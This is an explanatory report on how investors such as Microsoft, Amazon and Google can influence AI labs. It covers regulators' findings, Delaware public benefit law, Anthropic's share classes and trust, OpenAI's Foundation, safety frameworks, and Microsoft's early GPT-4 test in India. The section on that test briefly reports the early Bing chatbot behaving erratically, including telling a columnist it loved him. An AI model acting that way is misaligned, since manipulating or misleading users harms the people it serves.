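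Microsoft therefore probably saw the job offers mainly as protection. If the staff had left for different companies, Microsoft would still have had a licence to the existing models, but there would have been far fewer people to build new ones. Nadella had an incentive to describe his actions this way in court, because Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to abandon its charitable mission. But his account fits what Microsoft did in public, and the CMA found that the dismissal itself had nothing to do with Microsoft.

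The crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because the directors were not blocking a dangerous model and Microsoft was not demanding a release. Still, dismissing the chief executive was the nonprofit's strongest power over its company, and the board would have needed that power if a chief executive had ever insisted on an unsafe release. In November 2023, the directors learned that using it could lead most of the staff to leave, and that their largest investor would hire everyone who did.

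### Microsoft's say over the new board

During the crisis, Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella for his views on possible directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined OpenAI's board. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI appointed her in March 2024.

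Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the person who vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors, according to California Insider. Nadella said the board could have ignored him. The CMA's findings are closer to Nadella's account. It concluded that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive".

Even so, OpenAI, a charity meant to benefit humanity, let its largest investor comment on who should govern it, and Microsoft objected to two candidates for commercial reasons. This suggests that Altman thought it wise to choose directors Microsoft could accept, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft had a veto, since others may also have had doubts about Greene and Gordon. The case did not settle how much control Microsoft had, because Musk's claim against Microsoft was that it had aided a breach of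 OpenAI's charitable trust.

### What the observer seat was worth

In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It had learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before everyone else, so it had a clear reason to want one. An observer can hear about a dispute early and pass on the investor's concerns before the directors vote. But boards can usually ask observers to leave sensitive discussions, and a board planning to dismiss its chief executive would have good reason to do so.

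Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft had another reason to leave, which it did not mention. The CMA, the European Commission and the FTC were all looking into the partnership by then, and the seat could easily be cited as evidence that Microsoft had too much influence. OpenAI also decided to have no board observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners instead.

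Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that the seat gave Microsoft little. Microsoft's contract already provided for regular contact between senior decision-makers at the two companies, and the CMA found that Microsoft did engage regularly with OpenAI's management. The CMA still counted the loss of the seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence had limits.

### How the UK regulator measured influence

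UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company's policy, meaning how it behaves in the market and sets its commercial goals:

1. *Material influence* is the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing a proposal.
2. *De facto control* is the ability to determine it in practice.
3. *Legal control* normally comes from owning a majority of the votes.

An investor that could stop a lab from selling through a rival cloud might have material influence over the lab. If the investor could also decide which products the lab sold, to whom and at what price, it would probably have de facto control. There is no sharp line between the two, so the CMA looks at the whole relationship.

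An investor that gains a higher level of control, such as by moving from material influence to de facto control, can trigger a new review. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA could act in the OpenAI case only if Microsoft had made that move, because Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which helped its defence by putting that influence outside the time limit. OpenAI, by contrast, initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. By September 2024 it was describing levers that Microsoft held over five "critical inputs", though the CMA redacted what they were. OpenAI was then seeking more freedom from Microsoft, so it too had an interest in what it told the regulator.

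The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's governance, so its strongest means of influence were computing and intellectual property. OpenAI had to host its models and services on Azure, which limited its work with companies that used other clouds. According to internal documents and OpenAI's submissions, Microsoft could use the supply of computing to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The regulator redacted most of the examples in the published decision.

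In one partly public example from early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API instead, without OpenAI's help. It is unclear from the public text whether Microsoft refused or OpenAI dropped the idea.

The CMA also found that OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at its own business customers, and it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. OpenAI also raised money from new investors and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. In early 2023 Apple asked about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft eventually seemed content with a deal between Apple and OpenAI.

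In March 2025, after a 15-month investigation, the CMA decided that Microsoft did not currently control OpenAI's commercial policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers, including the end in January of Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity. The decision therefore leaves open whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when OpenAI could buy computing nowhere else. The CMA also did not conclude that the partnership was harmless to competition.

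### The UK decisions on Mistral and Anthropic

The CMA examined three other partnerships in 2024. In each case it had to establish that the investor had at least material influence and that the deal was large enough to review. A deal was large enough if the lab's UK revenue exceeded a threshold (then £70 million) or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

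| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No | A very small stake, and Mistral did not depend on Microsoft for computing or sales |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too low |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic could use other clouds and sellers |
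| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019, but no de facto control | OpenAI could still act against Microsoft's interests |

The Mistral decision set out the approach for the others. Microsoft had invested only about €15 million, but the CMA also treated computing commitments, distribution agreements and future joint projects as possible sources of influence, and asked whether they made the lab dependent on its partner. The law firm Weil noted that these cases let the CMA consider how contracts contribute to material influence, after several years of testing that concept on minority shareholdings.

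The CMA's decisions on Anthropic offer limited reassurance today. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because it stopped once it found the deal too small to review. Both decisions also predate Anthropic's largest commitments, including its take-or-pay contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic still buys from several suppliers, which was one of the CMA's reasons for clearing Google, but each contract is now far harder to exit.

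The test was also designed for competition policy, so a regulator would worry if Microsoft could make OpenAI refuse to sell to a rival. It would have much less reason to examine whether an investor could rush a lab through a month of safety testing, unless that also affected competition.

### Why the US dropped its plan to make Google sell

American officials briefly considered a much stronger remedy. After a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the Department of Justice asked the court that November to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. The department wanted to stop Google from using its money to dominate the next way of finding information.

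Anthropic opposed a forced sale of Google's stake, arguing that it would make it harder for the company to raise money and compete. In March 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the request, saying that a ban on Google's AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of future ones.

The documents in the case confirmed Nolan's report that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. They did not show that Google used its stake to direct Anthropic, and the department was concerned about Google's power over the market rather than over one lab. But an investor without votes can still matter. When the government proposed to remove Google as an investor, Anthropic went to court to keep it. Google was one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Anthropic would have lost money too, so Google did not need to ask for help.

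### Selling through companies that compete with you

Cloud marketplaces give investors a more everyday influence. Through Bedrock and similar services, a business can use Claude under its existing contract with a cloud company, which keeps a fee. EconoTimes reported that marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025.

Marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the first half, as EconoTimes reported earlier. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so marketplaces must have supplied about 40% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's dependence on them was falling, but they still brought in close to $7 billion that quarter.

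*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus obtained before the company published it. Amazon and Google received about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or about 16%. At the end of that year, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A dispute with either company could therefore delay cash that customers had already agreed to pay.

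A cloud company that sells Claude can put pressure on Anthropic without breaking a contract. It can give a competing model a better position in its catalogue, discount its own models, or tell its salespeople to recommend something else. A contract can require the company to list Claude, but it can hardly control how hard salespeople promote it. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies' views of its prices could affect how they allocate computing capacity and how hard they promote its products.

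Suppose one cloud company handles half of the marketplace sales, about $3.4 billion a quarter. If it promoted other models more heavily and a tenth of those customers switched, Anthropic would lose $340 million a quarter. The cloud company would lose about $54 million in fees, and would recover some or all of that if the customers chose another model on the same marketplace. Anthropic probably could not prove the cloud company had done this on purpose.

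The risk of losing customers on Amazon's Bedrock gives Anthropic another reason, besides its minimum payments, to keep its models on sale. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock has already approved Amazon's security, stored its data with Amazon and arranged to pay through Amazon. If Anthropic withdrew the newest Claude model, the bank could switch to an OpenAI or Amazon model on Bedrock in an afternoon. Anthropic might then lose the bank's business, while Amazon would keep it.

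Anthropic has leverage too. Customers who want Claude can buy it directly or through another cloud, though Amazon remains Anthropic's main cloud partner, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Google and Microsoft would welcome its customers. OpenAI lacked this protection while it could sell its API only through Azure.

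Amazon would also damage its own investment, as it would in a dispute over minimum payments. A 1% fall in the value of its Anthropic shares and notes would cost it about $2.4 billion on paper, more than four times the cloud company's quarterly fees in the example. Microsoft has a much smaller stake to protect and might be more willing to favour its own products or OpenAI's.

Rivalry between the cloud companies protects Anthropic best when one of them wants something the others do not, such as exclusive access to a new model, and much less when they all want the same thing. Each wants the newest Claude on the day its rivals get it, so parity terms like the one the FTC staff found are very valuable to them. If Anthropic wanted to test a risky model with a few customers on one cloud before offering it more widely, the other two would have a commercial reason to object.

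Anthropic can threaten to send its customers to another cloud only if they are willing to go, which also limits how much the rivalry between Amazon and Google helps it. A small software company might move from Amazon to Google in a few days, but a large bank could need months to move its data and repeat its security checks.

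## Do public benefit charters and special share classes protect a lab from its investors?

Public benefit charters and special share classes protect a lab's directors from shareholders who want more profit, but they don't release the lab from its contracts. If Anthropic's board held back a model that the company had promised to Amazon, Amazon could not vote the directors out and would probably lose a shareholder lawsuit against them, but it could still sue Anthropic for breach of contract.

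OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. These arrangements largely determine who would make a hard safety decision, but the labs' contracts with strategic investors determine much of what they would lose by making it.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

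A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects, but the law doesn't set how much weight each should get.

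Directors meet this duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose testers report that a model sometimes helps users plan attacks on water systems, and that a two-month delay would cost $2 billion. Directors who read the report and delay the model meet the standard, and they would almost certainly also meet it if they added a filter and released the model.

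The law therefore allows a PBC's directors to be cautious but does not require it. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product, but they would normally have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. A PBC's directors can justify it on the grounds that the risk to the public was too high.

Members of the public can't enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, while 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion.

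OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2% to sue its directors. Amazon paid $50 billion for about 5%, so 2% would probably cost around $20 billion. Microsoft and Amazon qualify, but a small shareholder who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission would need larger shareholders to join the suit. The statute counts outstanding shares and makes no exception for non-voting ones, so Amazon and Google could presumably sue Anthropic's directors too.

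Investors who sued the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) over how they balanced competing interests would have little chance of winning. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the balancing duty to the sale of a PBC in *Drakes Landing*. Directors who sell control of a company must normally seek the best price reasonably available, under the 1986 *Revlon* case. The judge held that this rule does not bind a PBC's directors because the law requires them to weigh other interests as well, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). He also held that the statute protected the directors from every claim against them, the law firm Gibson Dunn reported.

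This was the first written decision on the question, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). It concerned a sale rather than a delayed product, but the same section of the statute would govern both. An investor offering the highest price for a lab could not use *Revlon* to force the directors to accept.

### Why a charter does not cancel a contract

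The balancing duty governs how directors make decisions for the company, but a contract is the company's promise to someone else, who usually has no reason to care how the directors weighed their options. If a PBC signs a ten-year lease and its directors later decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, the company still owes the rent.

Delaware judges generally accept that a board may break a contract and pay damages if the directors honestly believe this serves the company. An AI lab's directors can therefore break a delivery promise for safety reasons without breaching their own duties, and the lab pays the damages rather than the directors.

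The balancing duty matters more before the lab signs the deal, when the directors can still refuse a fixed delivery date or insist on an exception for failed safety tests. A board that never asks for such an exception has probably still met its legal duty, since a reasonable person could approve the deal without it.

### Consent rights and section 122(18)

Investors can also use a contract to gain a say over the board. In the leading dispute, Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, had an agreement that required the board to get his consent before taking various actions. Delaware law gives the board the power to manage a company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the agreement invalid because it took away too much of that power.

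Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature quickly changed the law. Since August 2024, Section 122(18) has let a company make such contracts with "current or prospective stockholders", according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). The board decides what the company must get in return. The promise must be one the company could lawfully have put in its charter, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

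The Delaware Supreme Court then reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the consent rights were valid. The pension fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the signing, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The delay mattered because the court treated the agreement as voidable, so it stood unless someone challenged it in time, whereas a void agreement can be challenged no matter how much time has passed. The court chose "voidable" because Moelis could have put the same provisions in its charter, as the law firm McGuireWoods noted.

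Public benefit corporations are subject to the rest of Delaware's corporate law, so section 122(18) applies to them. Before taking $5 billion from a cloud company, a lab's board could promise not to sell through a rival cloud or replace its chief executive without the investor's consent. The investor would not need any voting power, and it would not need to own shares yet because the section covers prospective shareholders.

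A charter can limit such promises, because section 122(18) makes a promise unenforceable if it contradicts the charter. If Anthropic promised to let Google choose the directors whom the trust elects, Google could not enforce that promise. But a promise to consult Google before delaying a release would probably not contradict the charter.

No public document shows that Amazon or Google has a consent right over Anthropic's releases. The redacted parts of Anthropic's contracts could contain one, but a veto over releases would be hard to describe as immaterial to investors. Microsoft used to have a similar right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure.

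### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance structure "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, and only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between all holders | Yes |
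| N | Mainly strategic investors, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

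Class N keeps strategic investors out of ordinary votes, however much they invest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all the shares suppliers bought alongside the listing were also Class N. Delaware law would still give the class a vote on some charter changes, such as one that harmed Class N in particular. Amazon and Google hold most of the class and could probably block such a change.

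If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would become Class A shares and gain votes. But all Class A holders together have 49.9% of the vote, so the founders could still outvote them.

The founders can use their 50.1% only if most of them agree. Otherwise, their share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If 60% of Class A votes then favoured a proposal, the founders' share would also count as 60% in favour, and the public shareholders would in effect decide.

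The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, but the trust's share never expires. Class A holders will then elect three directors, and the trust will still elect four. A strategic investor would still have no ordinary vote, but it could gain influence by persuading large Class A holders.

Little is public about Class E. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The class carries no claim on profits.

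### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

The trust's four directors can outvote the three whom the general shareholders elect. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so those four could in principle remove Dario Amodei from that job, though he could remain a director. Neither the founders nor the trust can remove the other's directors.

The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. One of its four choices needs additional approval, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval were refused, the trust could freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders elect.

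An empty seat has the same effect. As loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026 because a director had resigned in May. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months he and the other two directors not chosen by the trust could have prevailed over the trust's three.

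Under the prospectus, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be right if the trust can block only a narrow set of decisions.

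Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the trust one such power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. By refusing, the trust could block a release justified this way.

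The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If an investor asked for a copy of such a model's weights, the trustees would learn of the request while their directors could still vote against it.

### Is the trust too weak?

Critics have questioned the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since before the company published the trust's terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another 2024 essay, found that the charter at the time set high thresholds for changing the trust's provisions, with one route requiring 85% of the voting power.

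The current structure has a different weak point. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably through Class E. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. Its four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

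The trust agreement is also hard to enforce. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the case. The calculation excludes the founders' special share. Even if only half of Anthropic's shares were Class A, 10% of them would have been worth about $55 billion at the listing price. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but any of them might be the party that broke it.

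The trust's designers saw shareholders' power to overrule it as a safeguard. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said large majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. A trust that nobody could change would also be dangerous if the trustees proved incompetent or came under someone else's control.

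The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" but also "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He noted that the founders helped to choose the first trustees.

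The trust is not fully independent of the founders, as critics say, but Amazon and Google can't overrule it, because their shares have no ordinary vote and don't count towards the 10% either. The trust gives Anthropic good protection against a strategic investor that wants to choose its directors, but less if the founders want the same thing as the investor. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. All of them have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

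### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI relies on a charity instead of a trust. Since October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, because it can appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of the company, compared with the Foundation's 26%, but its stake doesn't let it choose a director.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the conversion. They agreed not to object, but required that the Foundation keep its power over the directors and that its Safety and Security Committee be able to stop a release even when the model met OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

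The conditions also require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This goes well beyond Delaware's statute, which lets directors give shareholders' interests a great deal of weight. An investor who complained that a safety delay had cost it money would be relying on an interest the directors were not supposed to consider.

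The committee's power to halt a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because the committee can stop one model without removing anyone. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023.

The Foundation's independence is less certain, because many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with overlapping boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

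The attorneys general can enforce the conditions on OpenAI, whereas Anthropic has no public enforcer of this kind. But an attorney general can act only on problems they know about, and Aprill noted that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about their governance.

### If the directors want to break a delivery promise

Suppose a lab has promised its next model to a cloud company that owns 10% of the lab's shares. The lab must deliver the model by 1 March, and no other cloud may sell it for six months. The contract has no exception for safety. In February, testers find that the model can plan attacks on power grids and that its safeguards fail. The directors want to hold it back for at least six months.

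At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide on their own to withhold the model. If they wanted to release it, a majority of directors could overrule them. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releases, but a board's general power over management should be enough. The founders' company could replace its own three directors, but that would not change the outcome if the trust's four directors still opposed the release.

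At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release under the company's safety framework. The Foundation's committee could overrule that decision and halt the release. If the commercial directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
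| Who can insist on a delay | A majority of directors, and the trust in some cases | The Safety and Security Committee, or the directors |
| Which shareholders can sue over the balancing duty | Those with $2 million of shares | Those with 2% of the shares |
| Who can enforce the special safeguards | The trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company and some large shareholders | The attorneys general |
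| Who can sue over the broken promise | The cloud company | The cloud company |

The cloud company could sue as a shareholder or as a customer. As a shareholder, it could claim that the directors had given too little weight to investors' interests. It would probably lose against either lab, because the directors had read the test results and had a sensible reason to wait. It would have a much better case as a customer, since the lab had promised a model and not delivered it.

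Courts usually award enough money to put the injured company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the cloud company expected $5 billion of sales and a 16% fee, or $800 million, and would have spent $150 million on selling and support, its claim would start at $650 million. The lab could subtract whatever the cloud company earned by selling those customers another model. If the lab delivered the model in September and most customers had waited, the claim would be smaller. Many commercial contracts also cap damages.

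The cloud company might want the model rather than money. Courts order a company to perform a contract mainly when money would not adequately replace what was promised, and a leading AI model has few close substitutes. A contract can also state that either side may ask for such an order. But a judge would probably hesitate to force a lab to release a model that its own testers considered dangerous to power grids.

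The lab's promise to offer the model only through one company's cloud would be easier to enforce than a promise to release it. If the lab gave a few security researchers access through a rival cloud, a court could order it to stop. The lab might then have to test the model on its own computers or ask the company with exclusive rights for permission.

Damages of $650 million would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's reserves after its listing, and far less than the revenue it would lose by keeping a leading model off the market. The investment agreements may pose a larger contractual risk. If a serious breach let an investor withhold $10 billion of promised funding, the lab would lose about fifteen times the amount of the damages.

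OpenAI probably couldn't excuse a missed delivery by arguing that the committee's order left it no choice. The committee belongs to the Foundation that controls OpenAI, and a company can't normally escape a contract by pointing to a decision made within its own group. The contract could avoid this dispute by listing a halt by the committee among the events that extend the delivery date. Anthropic's trust has no general power to halt a release, so its contract would need to list something else, such as a decision under the Responsible Scaling Policy. An investor might object that Anthropic's own executives make that decision.

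## Can a lab delay or withhold a model that its investors expect?

Labs can delay models that their investors expect to sell, and they did so several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at hacking. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models and held back an upgrade called GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public evidence that an investor tried to prevent any of these decisions.

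In 2022, Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. Microsoft already had the model and a licence to use it, so OpenAI could keep GPT-4 out of its own products but had little power to keep it out of Microsoft's.

A lab's freedom to delay a model therefore depends partly on whether its investor already has a copy. It also depends on delivery dates and safety exceptions in contracts that the companies have mostly kept secret.

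### What the labs promise to do

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on the tests and safeguards it requires before it trains a model further or releases it. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it listed was a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the lab has the right safeguards.

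In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which dropped the promise (Anthropic 2026).

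The latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in AI research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress.

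- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are being careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

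Suppose Anthropic finished such a model in March, when its rivals were a year behind. It would have to hold the model back until its safeguards were ready. If a rival with weak safeguards announced a similar model in June, Anthropic would no longer have to wait, even if its own safeguards still had gaps.

In other cases, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". This promise covers a wide range of dangers, including cyberattacks. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

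OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision left OpenAI room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It sets a firmer rule, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards to reduce that risk. OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, under the conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025.

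Neither lab's framework exempts models that a partner hosts, but each framework is only the lab's own policy and does not bind the partner. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The officer could use this review to object to a delivery date with no exception for failed safety tests. The policy leaves open what happens if the officer finds a conflict in a contract that Anthropic has already signed.

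Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, which rules out Amazon and Google. But Anthropic may redact a report to comply with contracts, so the public might never learn that a partner's terms had affected its judgement. The reports must cover "publicly deployed" models and certain models used internally, but the requirements don't specify which group a model belongs to if only a few partners have it.

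OpenAI's governance framework covers partners in less detail. OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, but the framework has no specific rule for cloud companies that run OpenAI's models.

### What the law requires when a partner runs the model

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but the law does not set a level of risk at which a lab has to stop.

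Under the law, a lab deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If OpenAI gave Amazon a model to sell, OpenAI would therefore be deploying it and would have to follow its own framework. Amazon would not become a frontier developer just by hosting it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the damages a cloud company might claim for a late model. The law may help a lab more as a defence, since courts don't normally order a company to break the law. If a lab's framework forbids a release, and the law requires the lab to follow its framework, delivering the model to a partner would be illegal. The partner could reply that the lab wrote the framework and can change it. No published ruling appears to have tested this argument.

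Labs can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market. A lab can restrict a model by changing its licence, but this would be difficult if the lab had given an investor a fixed licence for several years.

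Under EU rules, the lab generally stays responsible for its model when a cloud company sells it. A company that changes a model substantially can become responsible for the new version, and the European Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training computation. Customising models for Amazon, as OpenAI promised, would probably use far less than that. OpenAI would therefore still have to assess the underlying model, though Amazon would decide which products to put it in.

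### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, as Microsoft explained in a 2023 submission to the UK government. A model that crossed one of the companies' agreed capability thresholds had to go through a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

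OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but some people in India had used an early version months before through Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described evidence that Microsoft was publicly testing the chatbot in November 2022. It already had some of the problems that became famous after its official launch in February, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India had encountered it months before that conversation.

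The New Yorker published the fullest account of the approval dispute in April 2026, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

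In June 2024, Microsoft told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the central facts, but the claim that OpenAI objected in advance rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

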